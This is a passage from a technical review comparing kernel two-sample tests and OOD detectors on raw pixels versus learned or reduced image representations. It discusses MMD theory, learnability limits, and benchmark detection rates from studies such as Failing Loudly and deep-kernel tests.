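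Pixels are not independent either. In the general formula of Ramdas and colleagues, ‖δ‖²/√Tr(Σ²) replaces Ψ²/√d, where Tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix Σ. Suppose all 3,072 values have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, as might happen if photographs differ in overall brightness. Then √Tr(Σ²) is about 923, compared with 55 for independent values. The theorem does not cover data with one direction of variation this dominant, but the chance variation in a comparison of means is still proportional to √Tr(Σ²). Differences in brightness among ordinary photographs can therefore hide a shift unrelated to brightness.

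### Why distances concentrate

The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term per pixel value. If the terms are nearly independent, large and small ones cancel out and the sum stays close to its average. For two draws from a standard normal distribution, the standard deviation of the distance is about 23% of its mean in 10 dimensions, but only 1.3% in 3,072 dimensions, where nearly all pairs of points are between 75 and 82 units apart.

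A Gaussian kernel depends only on distance, so when distances are nearly constant and the kernel's width is on the same scale, its values are nearly constant too. Comparing a large set from P with a large set from Q then reduces to comparing three typical distances: between two members of P, between two members of Q, and between a member of P and a member of Q. The energy distance, which is equivalent to an MMD with a particular kernel, combines these as twice the average distance between the sets minus the average distance within each. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) prove in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* that, if the coordinates are only weakly dependent, the leading term of the energy distance in high dimensions is zero exactly when P and Q have the same mean and the same total variance (the sum of the variances of all coordinates).

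The same approximation for a Gaussian kernel of width σ gives

MMD² ≈ (e^(−a/2σ²) − e^(−b/2σ²))² + 2e^(−(a+b)/2σ²) (1 − e^(−‖δ‖²/2σ²)),

where a and b are the total variances of P and Q and δ is the difference between their means. The first part measures the difference in total variance and the second the difference in means.

If two sets of photographs differ only in the objects shown, and have the same average image and the same total pixel variance, both parts of the formula are zero. The sets still differ in how pixels vary together. A Gaussian MMD can in principle detect this, but only through small deviations of distances from their typical values. In simulations by Ramdas and colleagues with equal means and unequal variances, the power of the Gaussian MMD tended to 1, while the power of a test for means did not exceed its false positive rate. They expect detecting such differences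 to take more samples than detecting differences in means.

Real image sets rarely match so closely. Photographs of ships tend to contain water and photographs of birds often contain sky, so their average colours differ, and an MMD on raw pixels can detect the change of class from the background. This detection is correct, since the distributions do differ, but the test could miss the change if the new objects were photographed against the old backgrounds.

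Chakraborty and Zhang propose replacing the usual distance with √(Σ_j |x_j − y_j|). The leading term is then zero only if each coordinate has the same distribution in P and Q. This makes the kernel distance also sensitive to changes in the spread or shape of any one pixel's values. But an object is a pattern across many pixels, and two sets of images can have the same distribution at every pixel while showing different patterns. Their framework also allows small groups of coordinates in place of single ones, but they leave the choice of groups to future work.

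Photographs also violate the assumption of weak dependence. In the example with correlations of 0.3, if the values are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 42% of its mean, compared with 2.6% for independent values. Distances between such images therefore concentrate much less than their number of pixels would suggest.

### Intrinsic dimension

An image with thousands of pixels can vary in only a few ways. For example, rotating a picture of a handwritten 8 changes many pixels, but the angle alone determines their values, so the rotated pictures lie on a curve in pixel space. A smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent is called a manifold. Its dimension, which is 1 for a curve, is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

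Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that the power of a kernel test can depend on the intrinsic dimension r instead of the number of pixels. Let Δ be the integral of (p − q)² over the manifold, where p and q are the two densities, and let β, at most 2, measure how smooth the densities are. The test succeeds if n exceeds a constant times

Δ^(−(2 + r/(2β))),

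provided that the kernel width shrinks at a suitable rate as n grows. The number of pixels does not appear. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) has a similar result for tests of whether two distributions differ near a given point, using nearest neighbours or kernel regression.

Cheng and Xie tested the prediction on two sets of images of rotated 8s, with a different distribution of angles in each set. When they increased the image size from 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 pixels, which raised the dimension from 100 to 1,600, the test's power held steady. The added pixels only showed the same shapes in finer detail, whereas each dimension that Reddi and colleagues added brought new random variation, so the two results don't contradict each other.

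Natural photographs fall somewhere between these cases. The result is of limited help with them, partly because a photograph can vary in many more ways than a rotated digit. For smooth densities with β = 2, halving Δ multiplies the sample size in the theorem by about 5 if r = 1, but by about 300 if r = 25. Cheng and Xie suspect that the true rate is better than the one they prove, and their conjecture would reduce the factor for r = 25 to about 17.

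Noise is a second limit. Images need not lie exactly on the manifold, but the theorem requires the length of the noise vector, taken over all pixels, to be at most about one kernel width. The width shrinks as n grows, so the noise must shrink too. In the experiment with rotated digits, Cheng and Xie added noise with a standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. At most widths the test worked about as well as on clean images, but at the narrowest width its power fell below that of the median heuristic.

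The median heuristic is a problem here because the width it gives does not shrink as the sample grows. For the rotated digits, it gave a width of about 70 per pixel (the kernel width divided by the square root of the number of pixels), while a width of 20 gave the best power. Cheng and Xie also compared about 6,000 ordinary MNIST digits with a set of the same size in which 2.5% of the images came from one cluster of similar 1s. A width of 25 per pixel separated the two sets more clearly than the median heuristic's width of 93. They ran this comparison on only one draw of the data, and they acknowledge that MNIST does not fit the theorem exactly, since the ten digits may form ten manifolds of different dimensions. Still, the result shows that a test on raw pixels can detect a small change in the mix of images if the sample is large and the kernel is narrow.

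### What no detector can learn without assumptions

A two-sample test uses a sample from Q, but a single-input detector must usually choose its score from ID data alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study when this can succeed. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm, given enough ID data, comes close to the best possible result within its class of scores or classifiers for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

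If every pair of ID and OOD distributions is allowed, the answer is no. Suppose the ID inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the OOD inputs are uniform on either its lower half or its upper half. Scoring low values as OOD in the first case, or high values in the second, gives an AUROC of 0.75. But the training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to use the same score for both. An equal mixture of the two OOD distributions is identical to the ID distribution, so any one score's AUROCs in the two cases average exactly 0.5, however much ID data is available.

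Fang and colleagues prove that even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap, the problem remains unlearnable, in terms of both error rate and AUROC, for classes of detectors with limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks. For fully connected networks, it becomes learnable without further assumptions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Stored images technically meet this condition, but there are 256^3,072 possible CIFAR-10 images, a number with more than 7,000 digits. A more useful exception is when only a finite number of ID distributions are possible and one detector can do nearly as well as possible on ID data and on every permitted kind of OOD data at once. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

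Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker definition of learnability that allows the required sample size to depend on the distributions. Even under this definition, and with no limit on the detector's complexity, OOD detection is not guaranteed to be learnable when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. The guarantee fails because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many ID distributions that differ in the space between the observed points.

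Detection becomes possible if the ID and OOD regions are more than a known distance τ apart, or if they do not overlap and one of the two densities is smooth enough. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input only if no OOD distribution compatible with the sample could have produced it. With a gap of τ, this is a nearest-neighbour rule that accepts every input within τ of a training input and rejects the rest.

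The gap must exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Garov and Chaudhuri expect gaps where classes or styles differ, or in the feature space of a suitably trained network. In pixel space, a photograph of a wolf may be closer to some photograph of a dog than two photographs of dogs are to each other, in which case no useful τ exists. Even with a gap, the training inputs must come within τ of nearly all future ID inputs, and the number required can grow exponentially with dimension. A detector's success therefore depends on an assumption about distances that may hold in one space and fail in the other, so these theorems do not favour raw data over features.

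### Does the definition of OOD require raw data?

In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) object on principle to detecting OOD inputs from learned features. They criticize a detector that measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each class. They argue that the ID distribution is defined on pixels, so OOD must be too, and a detector that works in feature space does not conform to that definition. They add that a classifier learns its features from ID data only, so nothing guarantees how those features behave on other data.

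The argument is partly right, because a feature-based test can miss a shift in the pixels. But the definition only determines what counts as OOD, and a user must still choose how to detect it from a limited sample. Features are computed from the pixels, so if a feature-based test finds a real difference, the pixel distribution has also shifted in the sense that Vernekar and colleagues require.

The definition of OOD also doesn't single out distances between pixel values. If the same reversible formula brightens the mid-tones of every image in both sets, P and Q are equal afterwards only if they were equal before, but the distances between images change, and the ranking of images by density may change too. A kernel on raw pixels therefore depends on how the camera or file format encodes brightness, which the definition does not specify. Vernekar and colleagues also detect OOD inputs without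 using pixel distances. They use a neural network to generate artificial outliers in pixel space, train a classifier to put them in an extra class, and use the probability of that class as the OOD score.

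## Experiments on sets: raw pixels and reduced representations

We cannot determine from theory whether a reduced representation of real photographs preserves enough of a shift to improve a two-sample test. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser and colleagues measured this by running the same tests on raw pixels and on several reduced representations of the same images, then counting how often each combination of test and representation detected a simulated shift.

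They applied MMD to six representations:

- Raw pixels are the 784 values of an MNIST digit or the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in pixel space along which the training images vary most. They kept 32 directions, which account for about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10.
- A sparse random projection computes 32 sums of pixel values, with random weights that are mostly zero.
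- A trained autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to 32 numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Training reduces the rebuilding error, and the test uses only the 32 numbers.
- An untrained autoencoder compresses images with the same kind of network, but its weights keep their random starting values.
- Softmax outputs are the ten class probabilities from a ResNet-18 trained to classify the images.

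Only the trained autoencoder and the classifier provide learned features. The untrained autoencoder is a fixed random function, like the random projection, but it is nonlinear and starts from small patches of neighbouring pixels.

### Black-box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proposed testing a classifier's predictions instead of its inputs. They considered label shift, in which the proportions of the classes change but the images within each class look the same. In their example, 0.1% of the patients in the training data have pneumonia, and a few months later the classifier flags 5% of patients.

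Let C_ij be the probability that the classifier predicts class i for an image of class j. Under label shift these probabilities stay the same, so the share of predictions for class i in the new data is

q(ŷ = i) = Σ_j C_ij q(y = j).

If the matrix C is invertible, different class proportions always produce different proportions of predicted classes, so comparing the predictions can reveal any label shift, even if the classifier is poor. For example, suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If a share π of patients is sick, it flags a share 0.1 + 0.7π of all patients, which rises with π. A classifier that flags half of each group has a matrix that is not invertible, and it flags half of all patients whatever π is.

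On MNIST, Lipton and colleagues found that this test had more power than kernel tests run directly on the images. It nearly matched a test that compared the true labels, and it had more power with better classifiers. The guarantee requires that every class in the new data also occurs in the training data, and that the distribution of images within each class stays the same, so it does not cover unseen classes or added noise. Rabanser and colleagues still tried the method on noise and other changes to the images.

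### Testing one dimension at a time

As an alternative to MMD, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares two samples of a single numerical variable. Its statistic is the largest gap, over all values z, between the proportions of the two samples at or below z.

A representation with K numbers needs K such tests, and with enough tests some will give a small p-value by chance. With the Bonferroni correction, the detector therefore reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. This keeps the overall false positive rate at most α, regardless of how the numbers depend on one another. At α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.005 for ten softmax outputs, 0.0016 for 32 features and 0.000016 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

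The threshold for raw pixels is very strict for small samples. With ten images in each sample, the smallest p-value a KS test can give is about 0.000011, and it gives this only if all of a pixel's values in one sample lie above all its values in the other. The per-dimension test also cannot detect changes in how pixels vary together if each pixel's own distribution stays the same, whereas a Gaussian MMD can.

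### The simulated shifts

For CIFAR-10, Rabanser and colleagues used 40,000 images for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. They fitted the reductions on training images, applied a shift to the test images, and compared these with unaltered validation images. There were ten shifts:

- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, apparently on the pixel scale from 0 to 255 (three shifts).
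- Combinations of rotation, displacement and zoom at three strengths. The weakest used rotations of 10 degrees and displacements of 5%, and the strongest used 90 degrees and 40% (three shifts).
- Adversarial images, which the fast gradient sign method produces by moving pixels slightly in the direction that increases a classifier's error.
- Removal of images from class 0, which is the digit 0 in MNIST and airplanes in CIFAR-10.
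- Removal of images from class 0, plus medium rotation, displacement and zoom for half of the images.
- Images from class 0 only, some of them with medium rotation, displacement and zoom.

Each shift came in three versions that affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. The tests used between 10 and 10,000 test images at a significance level of 5% and were repeated on five random splits. MMD tests used at most 1,000 images because of the computation they require. An overall detection rate thus averages about 300 tests (ten shifts × three percentages × five splits × two image sets).

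### Detection rates

The table gives the share of shifts detected, by number of test images.

| Test and representation | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.55 | – |
| MMD, PCA | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.55 | – |
| MMD, random projection | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.54 | – |
| MMD, untrained autoencoder | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.61 | – |
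| MMD, trained autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.59 | – |
| MMD, softmax outputs | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.50 | – |
| KS, raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| KS, untrained autoencoder | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| KS, softmax outputs | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

MMD on raw pixels detected few shifts with small samples, and it missed nearly half of them even with 1,000 images. The untrained autoencoder was the best representation for MMD, or tied for best, at every sample size. Its advantage over raw pixels was largest at 50 images. MMD detected about as many shifts with 100 images using the untrained autoencoder as it did with 500 using raw pixels.

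This gain cannot come from learning, because the autoencoder was untrained. Training it lowered the detection rates slightly. The random projection, which is also untrained, did no better than raw pixels, so the gain probably comes from the autoencoder's nonlinearity or its use of neighbouring pixels. The study does not test these two explanations separately.

The random projection also did hardly any worse than raw pixels, although it kept only 32 numbers per image. If pixels were independent, the projection would have lost much of the test's power. The PCA result suggests that it didn't because most of the variation in these images lies along a few dozen directions.

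Softmax outputs gave the best results with the KS test, but with MMD they gave the worst results at 1,000 images. At that size, MMD detected 50% of the shifts on softmax outputs and 55% on raw pixels, a difference of about 15 tests out of 300. From 10 to 500 images, MMD did slightly better on softmax outputs. Overall, softmax outputs seem to have brought MMD little benefit. Switching from MMD to KS on the same outputs raised the detection rate at 1,000 images by 20 percentage points, more than any change of representation did for MMD.

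A likely reason is that a good classifier's probabilities are mostly near 0 or 1. If a shift lowers a typical top probability from 0.999 to 0.98, the distances between softmax outputs barely change, because two confident predictions for different classes are about 1.4 apart. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect a small but consistent drop.

Two other uses of a classifier did worse. Using only the predicted class, without probabilities, gave a detection rate of 0.46 at 1,000 images. A domain classifier, which is trained on half of the data to distinguish reference images from new ones and then tested on the other half, reached 0.51. With ten images, it detected almost nothing.

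### How much depends on the kernel

The comparison between representations may also reflect differences in kernel width. Rabanser and colleagues give their kernel as exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance. Because the distance is squared but σ is not, the similarities depend on the scale of the data. If their code follows this formula and stores pixels as values from 0 to 1, two MNIST digits at the median distance, roughly 10, have a similarity of e^(−10), or about 0.00005. For softmax outputs, the median distance is about 1.4 and the similarity is 0.24. The kernel for raw pixels may therefore have been much too narrow.

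Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, repeated the benchmark with an MMD test that combines Laplace kernels of eleven widths. They name no reduction step, so the test apparently used raw pixels. It detected 40% of the shifts at 50 images, 43% at 100 and 58% at 1,000, close to the rates for the untrained autoencoder with a single kernel. At 10,000 images it detected 79%, the same as the KS test on softmax outputs. Much of the apparent weakness of raw pixels could therefore come from the choice of kernel, although no experiment has repeated the original study with only the kernel changed.

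Kübler and colleagues also tested a learned detector on raw pixels and on softmax outputs. The detector trains a model on half of each sample to output 1 for reference images and 0 for new ones. It then compares the model's average outputs on the remaining halves, using a permutation test to get the p-value. With 50 images, it detected 37% of the shifts from raw pixels and 42% from softmax outputs. With 10,000 images, raw pixels did better, at 87% compared with 72%.

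Noise accounts for much of the reversal. With 10,000 images, the learned detector found small noise in 80% of tests on raw pixels but only 3% of tests on softmax outputs, no more than the expected false-alarm rate. For medium noise, the rates were 83% and 13%. The classifier's probabilities hardly change under such noise, so a larger sample does not help much. Although the detector is not an MMD test, its results show that softmax outputs lose most of the evidence of these shifts that raw pixels contain.

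Software documentation nonetheless tends to present reduction as the normal first step. Seldon's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy drift detector on CIFAR-10*, an example for the open-source library Alibi Detect, cites *Failing Loudly* and applies MMD only to the outputs of an untrained encoder or a classifier's softmax layer. With either reduction, the detector flagged noise, motion blur, changed brightness and pixelation, but not unaltered images. However, the corruptions were at the highest of five levels and each batch held 10,000 images, which makes detection easier. The example also doesn't test raw pixels, so it cannot show that reduction was necessary.

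### Which shifts the tests found

The overall rates hide large differences between shifts. For 1,000 test images, Rabanser and colleagues report these rates for the two best combinations, with 30 tests behind each figure:

| Shift | KS, softmax outputs | MMD, untrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Small noise | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Medium noise | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Large noise | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small rotation, displacement and zoom | 0.70 | 0.63 |
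| Medium rotation, displacement and zoom | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Large rotation, displacement and zoom | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Adversarial images | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Removal of class 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Removal of class 0, plus medium image changes | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Class 0 only, plus medium image changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The softmax outputs had a higher average mostly because they did better on adversarial images and on rotation, displacement and zoom. The untrained autoencoder did slightly better on medium and large noise. A benchmark with more kinds of noise and no adversarial images would have narrowed or reversed the gap, so the averages do not establish a general ranking.

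The detection rates for class removal are low partly because the shift can be small. Removing 10% of class 0 lowers its share of the images from 10% to 9.1%. With 1,000 images on each side, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is about 1.3 percentage points. Even a test that used the true labels would detect this shift only about one time in ten. It would nearly always detect the removal of half or all of the class, so its average detection rate over the three versions would be about 0.7.

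The percentage of images affected mattered for the other shifts too. With 1,000 images, MMD on the untrained autoencoder's representation detected 78% of the shifts that affected every image, 60% of those that affected half the images and 44% of those that affected a tenth. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit the last case better, but their study cannot test this because it evaluates detection only on whole batches.

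### A shift inside MNIST

They also tested MNIST's original split into training and test images, which researchers usually assume come from the same distribution. The tests indicated a shift. The images that the domain classifier ranked as most anomalous were often sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred.

A KS test on the raw pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. This overstates the evidence because the authors chose the sixes after looking at the data. But multiplying the p-value by 784 for the number of pixels and by 10 for the number of digits still gives only about 0.000002. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and a test on raw pixels is enough to detect it.

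The shift did not appear to harm classification, and a larger shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects from many angles, did not either. The tests detected the difference between views at 0 to 175 degrees and views at 180 to 355 degrees, but the classifier remained accurate on the second group.

### The 2026 reproduction

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced part of the benchmark before using similar tests on a large e-commerce table. It re-ran MMD on raw pixels, and the KS test on raw pixels and on random projections. With 1,000 images, MMD's detection rate was within 0.007 of the original. Across sample sizes, each method's average error was between 0.030 and 0.053. The largest discrepancies, about 0.14, were for the random projections, and one of them remains unexplained.

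In the reproduction, MMD on raw pixels also detected a little over half of these shifts with 1,000 images. The reproduction did not include the autoencoders or the softmax outputs, so it cannot confirm that reduced representations improve detection.

Pullu and colleagues break down the raw-pixel results by image set, which the original tables do not. With 1,000 images, MMD detected 7% of the adversarial shifts on CIFAR-10 (1 test in 15), about what false alarms alone would produce. The KS tests on raw pixels and on random projections detected none. Adversarial changes are too small to alter the pixel distributions much.

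In the original study, the KS test on softmax outputs detected 25 of the 30 adversarial shifts across MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each dataset had 15, so the test detected at least 10 on CIFAR-10. This is the clearest advantage for learned features in the benchmark, though adversarial shifts have to be created deliberately.

The results differed for class removal, where MMD on raw pixels detected 60% of the removals on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, while the KS tests reached at most 27% and 13%. The MNIST rate is not far below the roughly 70% expected from counting the true labels. Zeros share a ring shape with an empty centre, so removing them changes the pixel distribution consistently. Airplanes vary much more in position and background, which may explain the lower rate on CIFAR-10.

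Together, the two rates correspond to 13 detections in 30 tests. In the original study, the KS test on softmax outputs detected the shift 12 times and MMD on the untrained autoencoder 9 times. These counts come from separate runs and are too small to rank the methods, but they don't suggest that raw pixels are worse for this shift, even though black-box shift detection was designed for such changes in class proportions.

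When a shift combined image changes with class removal or a single class, all three tests on raw or projected pixels reached 100% on MNIST and about 60% on CIFAR-10. The KS test on raw pixels was more sensitive to noise than MMD. When noise affected every image, the median p-value of the KS test fell below 0.05 with 50 images, while MMD needed 1,000. In MNIST, many pixels near the border are zero in nearly every image, so even slight noise sharply changes their individual distributions but hardly changes the distances between images.

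The original tables list no false positive rates. Pullu and colleagues checked the random Fourier feature version of MMD on 60 comparisons without a shift, and its false positive rate was consistent with 5% at every sample size. They also tried the sliced Wasserstein distance, which averages one-dimensional comparisons along random directions, with a fixed threshold instead of a permutation test. It raised false alarms in 50% to 100% of the comparisons, so its detection rates on this benchmark are very weak evidence that it can detect shifts.

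### Unseen classes

The ten simulated shifts change the appearance of the images or the proportions of the classes, but none is a semantic shift. Softmax outputs may not work as well on semantic shifts, because a classifier may confidently assign images of an unseen class to a familiar one.

Some kernel-test studies come closer to this case by comparing sets of MNIST images that contain different digits. In *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025), one set contains the digits 2, 4, 8 and 9 and the other 3, 4, 7 and 9, so half of the classes in the second set are missing from the first. With 100 images from each set, the power of all five tests fell as the sets shared more digits, as expected, since the unseen digits then make up a smaller part of the batch.

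*Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) also compares sets of different digits. On clean or slightly noisy images, a single Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic did about as well as tests that combine several kernels. When the images had both noise and reduced contrast, the combined kernels had more power. Both studies compare kernel tests only with one another, so neither shows whether learned features would have found the unseen digits with fewer images.

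## Experiments on sets: pretrained features and learned kernels

*Failing Loudly* computed MMD on features from networks that were either trained only on unshifted images from the same dataset or left untrained. A user can instead take features from a network pretrained on a large dataset such as ImageNet, or train a new network to tell the two sets apart.

### Pixel distances and ResNet distances

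Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) computed the same distances on pixels and on network features in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*. They wanted to measure how well a generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images like those it was trained on. They used photographs of faces and bedrooms, usually in sets of 2,000, and took features from a 34-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet.

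One experiment compared a set of real images with a set that mixed real and GAN images. A useful distance should grow with the share of GAN images, and MMD did so on both pixels and features. On pixels, the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far images must move to turn one set into the other, failed this test, as did a distance based on nearest neighbours. MMD on pixels also responded correctly when Xu and colleagues replaced clusters of similar images with the cluster centres, or removed clusters. None of these experiments gives a reason to compute MMD on features instead of pixels.

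Xu and colleagues base their case for features mainly on a different experiment, with two sets of real images. They shifted some images in the second set by up to 4 pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees. As the share of altered images rose, every distance computed on pixels rose too, while the distances computed on features stayed almost constant. They count the pixel result as a failure because a generator should not be penalised for a face that is slightly off centre.

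The same sensitivity to rotation can be useful for monitoring a classifier, because rotation can reduce accuracy and a distance that ignores it would give no warning of the loss. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured how much accuracy three ImageNet classifiers lost on rotated photographs. ResNet50 lost 3.7 percentage points at 5 degrees, 8.0 at 10 degrees and 12.1 at 20 degrees. MobileNetV3-S, a smaller network, lost 2.8, 7.0 and 15.3 points at the same angles.

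If rotations are common and harmless in an application, the user can add rotated images to the reference set. When the reference and test sets contain the same mix of rotations, there is no rotation shift for MMD on pixels to detect, but it can still detect other changes. Rotation-invariant features make this step unnecessary, but they also make it impossible to detect the rotation caused by a camera slipping on its mount.

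### Training a kernel for the test

Liu and colleagues' deep kernel multiplies a Gaussian kernel q on raw pixels by a term containing a second Gaussian kernel on learned features φ. A weight ε in that term keeps part of q in the result whatever the features are. For images, φ is a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. q keeps the kernel characteristic and stops the network from treating two very different images as nearly identical during training.

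Unlike Xu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues do not take φ from another task. They train it on images from both sets to maximise the ratio MMD²/σ₁, which largely determines power in large samples. To estimate this ratio, write s(z, A) for the average similarity between an image z and the images in a set A. If A holds x_1, …, x_n and B holds y_1, …, y_n, let

h_i = [s(x_i, A) − s(x_i, B)] + [s(y_i, B) − s(y_i, A)].

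The average of the h_i estimates the squared MMD, and four times their variance estimates σ₁². The criterion is therefore roughly

J = mean(h) / (2 · sd(h)).

The exact version omits comparisons between images with the same index from the average and adds a tiny constant to the variance to keep the ratio finite. A kernel gets a high J if images consistently resemble their own set more than the other set. A large average that comes from a few unusual images raises J less, because those images also raise the standard deviation.

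The test then has three steps:

1. Split each set into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, adjust the network's weights, ε and the widths of both Gaussian kernels in small steps that increase J.
3. Fix the kernel and run a permutation test on the test part.

*Meta Two-Sample Testing* (2021) warns that if a kernel is fitted and tested on the same data, it will fit chance differences between the two sets, and the test will reject P = Q far too often. The alternative to splitting the data is to retrain the network for every permutation, which would take far too long.

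Liu and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs collected to match CIFAR-10. They trained on 1,000 images from each set, tested on 1,031 and averaged the results over ten repetitions. The deep kernel detected the difference in 74.4% of tests, and a Gaussian kernel on pixels detected it in 31.6%. This comparison of raw and learned representations is unusually fair because Liu and colleagues used the same split for both tests and chose the Gaussian width by the same criterion as the deep kernel.

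However, another test with a Gaussian kernel on the inputs detected the difference 58.8% of the time. This test compares the mean embeddings of the two sets at a few points that it chooses using the training part. It closes nearly two-thirds of the gap without a neural network. It also beat two tests that train a neural classifier to tell the sets apart, which reached 45.2% and 52.9%. A kernel test on raw pixels can therefore detect the difference more often than the 31.6% suggests.

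The benefit of a deep kernel also depends on the data. When Liu and colleagues compared MNIST digits with GAN imitations, the deep kernel had a power of 0.996 with 400 images per set, and the Gaussian kernel on pixels had 0.363. With 1,000 images per set, their powers were 1.000 and 0.894. The gap was smaller when they compared two kinds of particle collision, with each collision described by only four numbers. With 5,000 collisions per set, the deep kernel had a power of 0.699 and the Gaussian kernel on the raw numbers had 0.659. Both reached 1.000 with 10,000.

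On the MNIST task with 400 images, the network's training objective affected test power more than the raw-pixel factor in the kernel did. Removing that factor lowered the power from 0.996 to 0.976, while training the full kernel as a classifier lowered it to 0.803 and training it to maximise the MMD alone lowered it to 0.760. A large MMD does not give the test high power if the MMD estimate varies too much between samples.

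*Meta Two-Sample Testing* notes that with too few images from the new distribution, the estimate of J is poor and a deep kernel overfits. Old data are usually easier to get than new data, so *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) extends the method to sets of different sizes. In the comparison with CIFAR-10.1, using more of the CIFAR-10 images increased the test's power.

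A test can also combine several simple kernels, which requires no training. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) describes two such tests. MMDAgg runs a test for each of several Gaussian kernels and corrects for the number of tests, while MMD-FUSE uses a soft maximum to merge the kernels' results into one statistic. Both can run on pixels or features. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) still lists both the data representation and the kernel as major influences on the power of MMD tests.

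A network can also learn to compare two sets without a kernel. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests*, draw x from P and y from Q, then pick a point z on the line between them, measuring its position from x or y at random. If P = Q, knowing z doesn't help predict the direction from x to y, so the average of y − x given z is zero. A network learns this average on one part of the data, and the test checks whether its predictions agree with the actual differences y − x on the rest. They report that the test is particularly good at distinguishing images from different sources.

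### Contrastive features

A pretrained network does not have to learn from the new images. In the workshop paper *Contrastive Self-supervision Defines General-Purpose Similarity Functions*, Guille-Escuret, Rodríguez and colleagues applied MMD to features from contrastive learning, and they extended the work in *CADet* (2022). Contrastive learning needs no class labels. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping, blurring or changing the colours. The network learns to give similar features to copies of the same image and dissimilar features to copies of different images.

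They used a ResNet50 that had learned from ImageNet in this way, with 2,048 features f(x), and replaced the Gaussian kernel with cosine similarity:

k(x, y) = f(x) · f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖).

With this kernel, the MMD is the distance between the two sets' averages of the normalized feature vector f(x)/‖f(x)‖. It cannot detect a shift that leaves this average unchanged, so the kernel is not characteristic.

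It still detected the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 with far fewer images than the deep kernel used. The table shows the share of 100 tests that detected this difference, for contrastive features and for features from a ResNet50 trained with class labels.

| Images per set | Contrastive features | Supervised features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.154 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 0.325 | 0.135 |
| 200 | 0.702 | 0.305 |
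| 500 | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 200 images, contrastive features came close to the deep kernel's 74.4%, which took about 2,000 images including those for training. With 100 images, they matched the 31.6% of the Gaussian kernel on pixels, which also had about 2,000. These counts exclude the ImageNet photographs used for pretraining, and Guille-Escuret and colleagues acknowledge that this extra data makes a fair comparison difficult. Needing fewer images is still a practical advantage, because the pretraining is done once and a user can then test many batches. Contrastive features may have outperformed supervised ones partly because a classifier can discard differences that don't help separate the classes.

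They also tested ImageNet features on sets of only 3 to 20 images. The AUROC measures how well the test separates whole shifted sets from unshifted ones. On ImageNet-O, a collection of photographs of classes absent from ImageNet, contrastive features gave an AUROC of 0.643 with 3 images and 0.976 with 20. On photographs of plants from iNaturalist, they gave 0.883 and 0.995. Guille-Escuret and colleagues attribute the plant result to the similarity of the images to one another, which a set-level test can use but a single-input score cannot.

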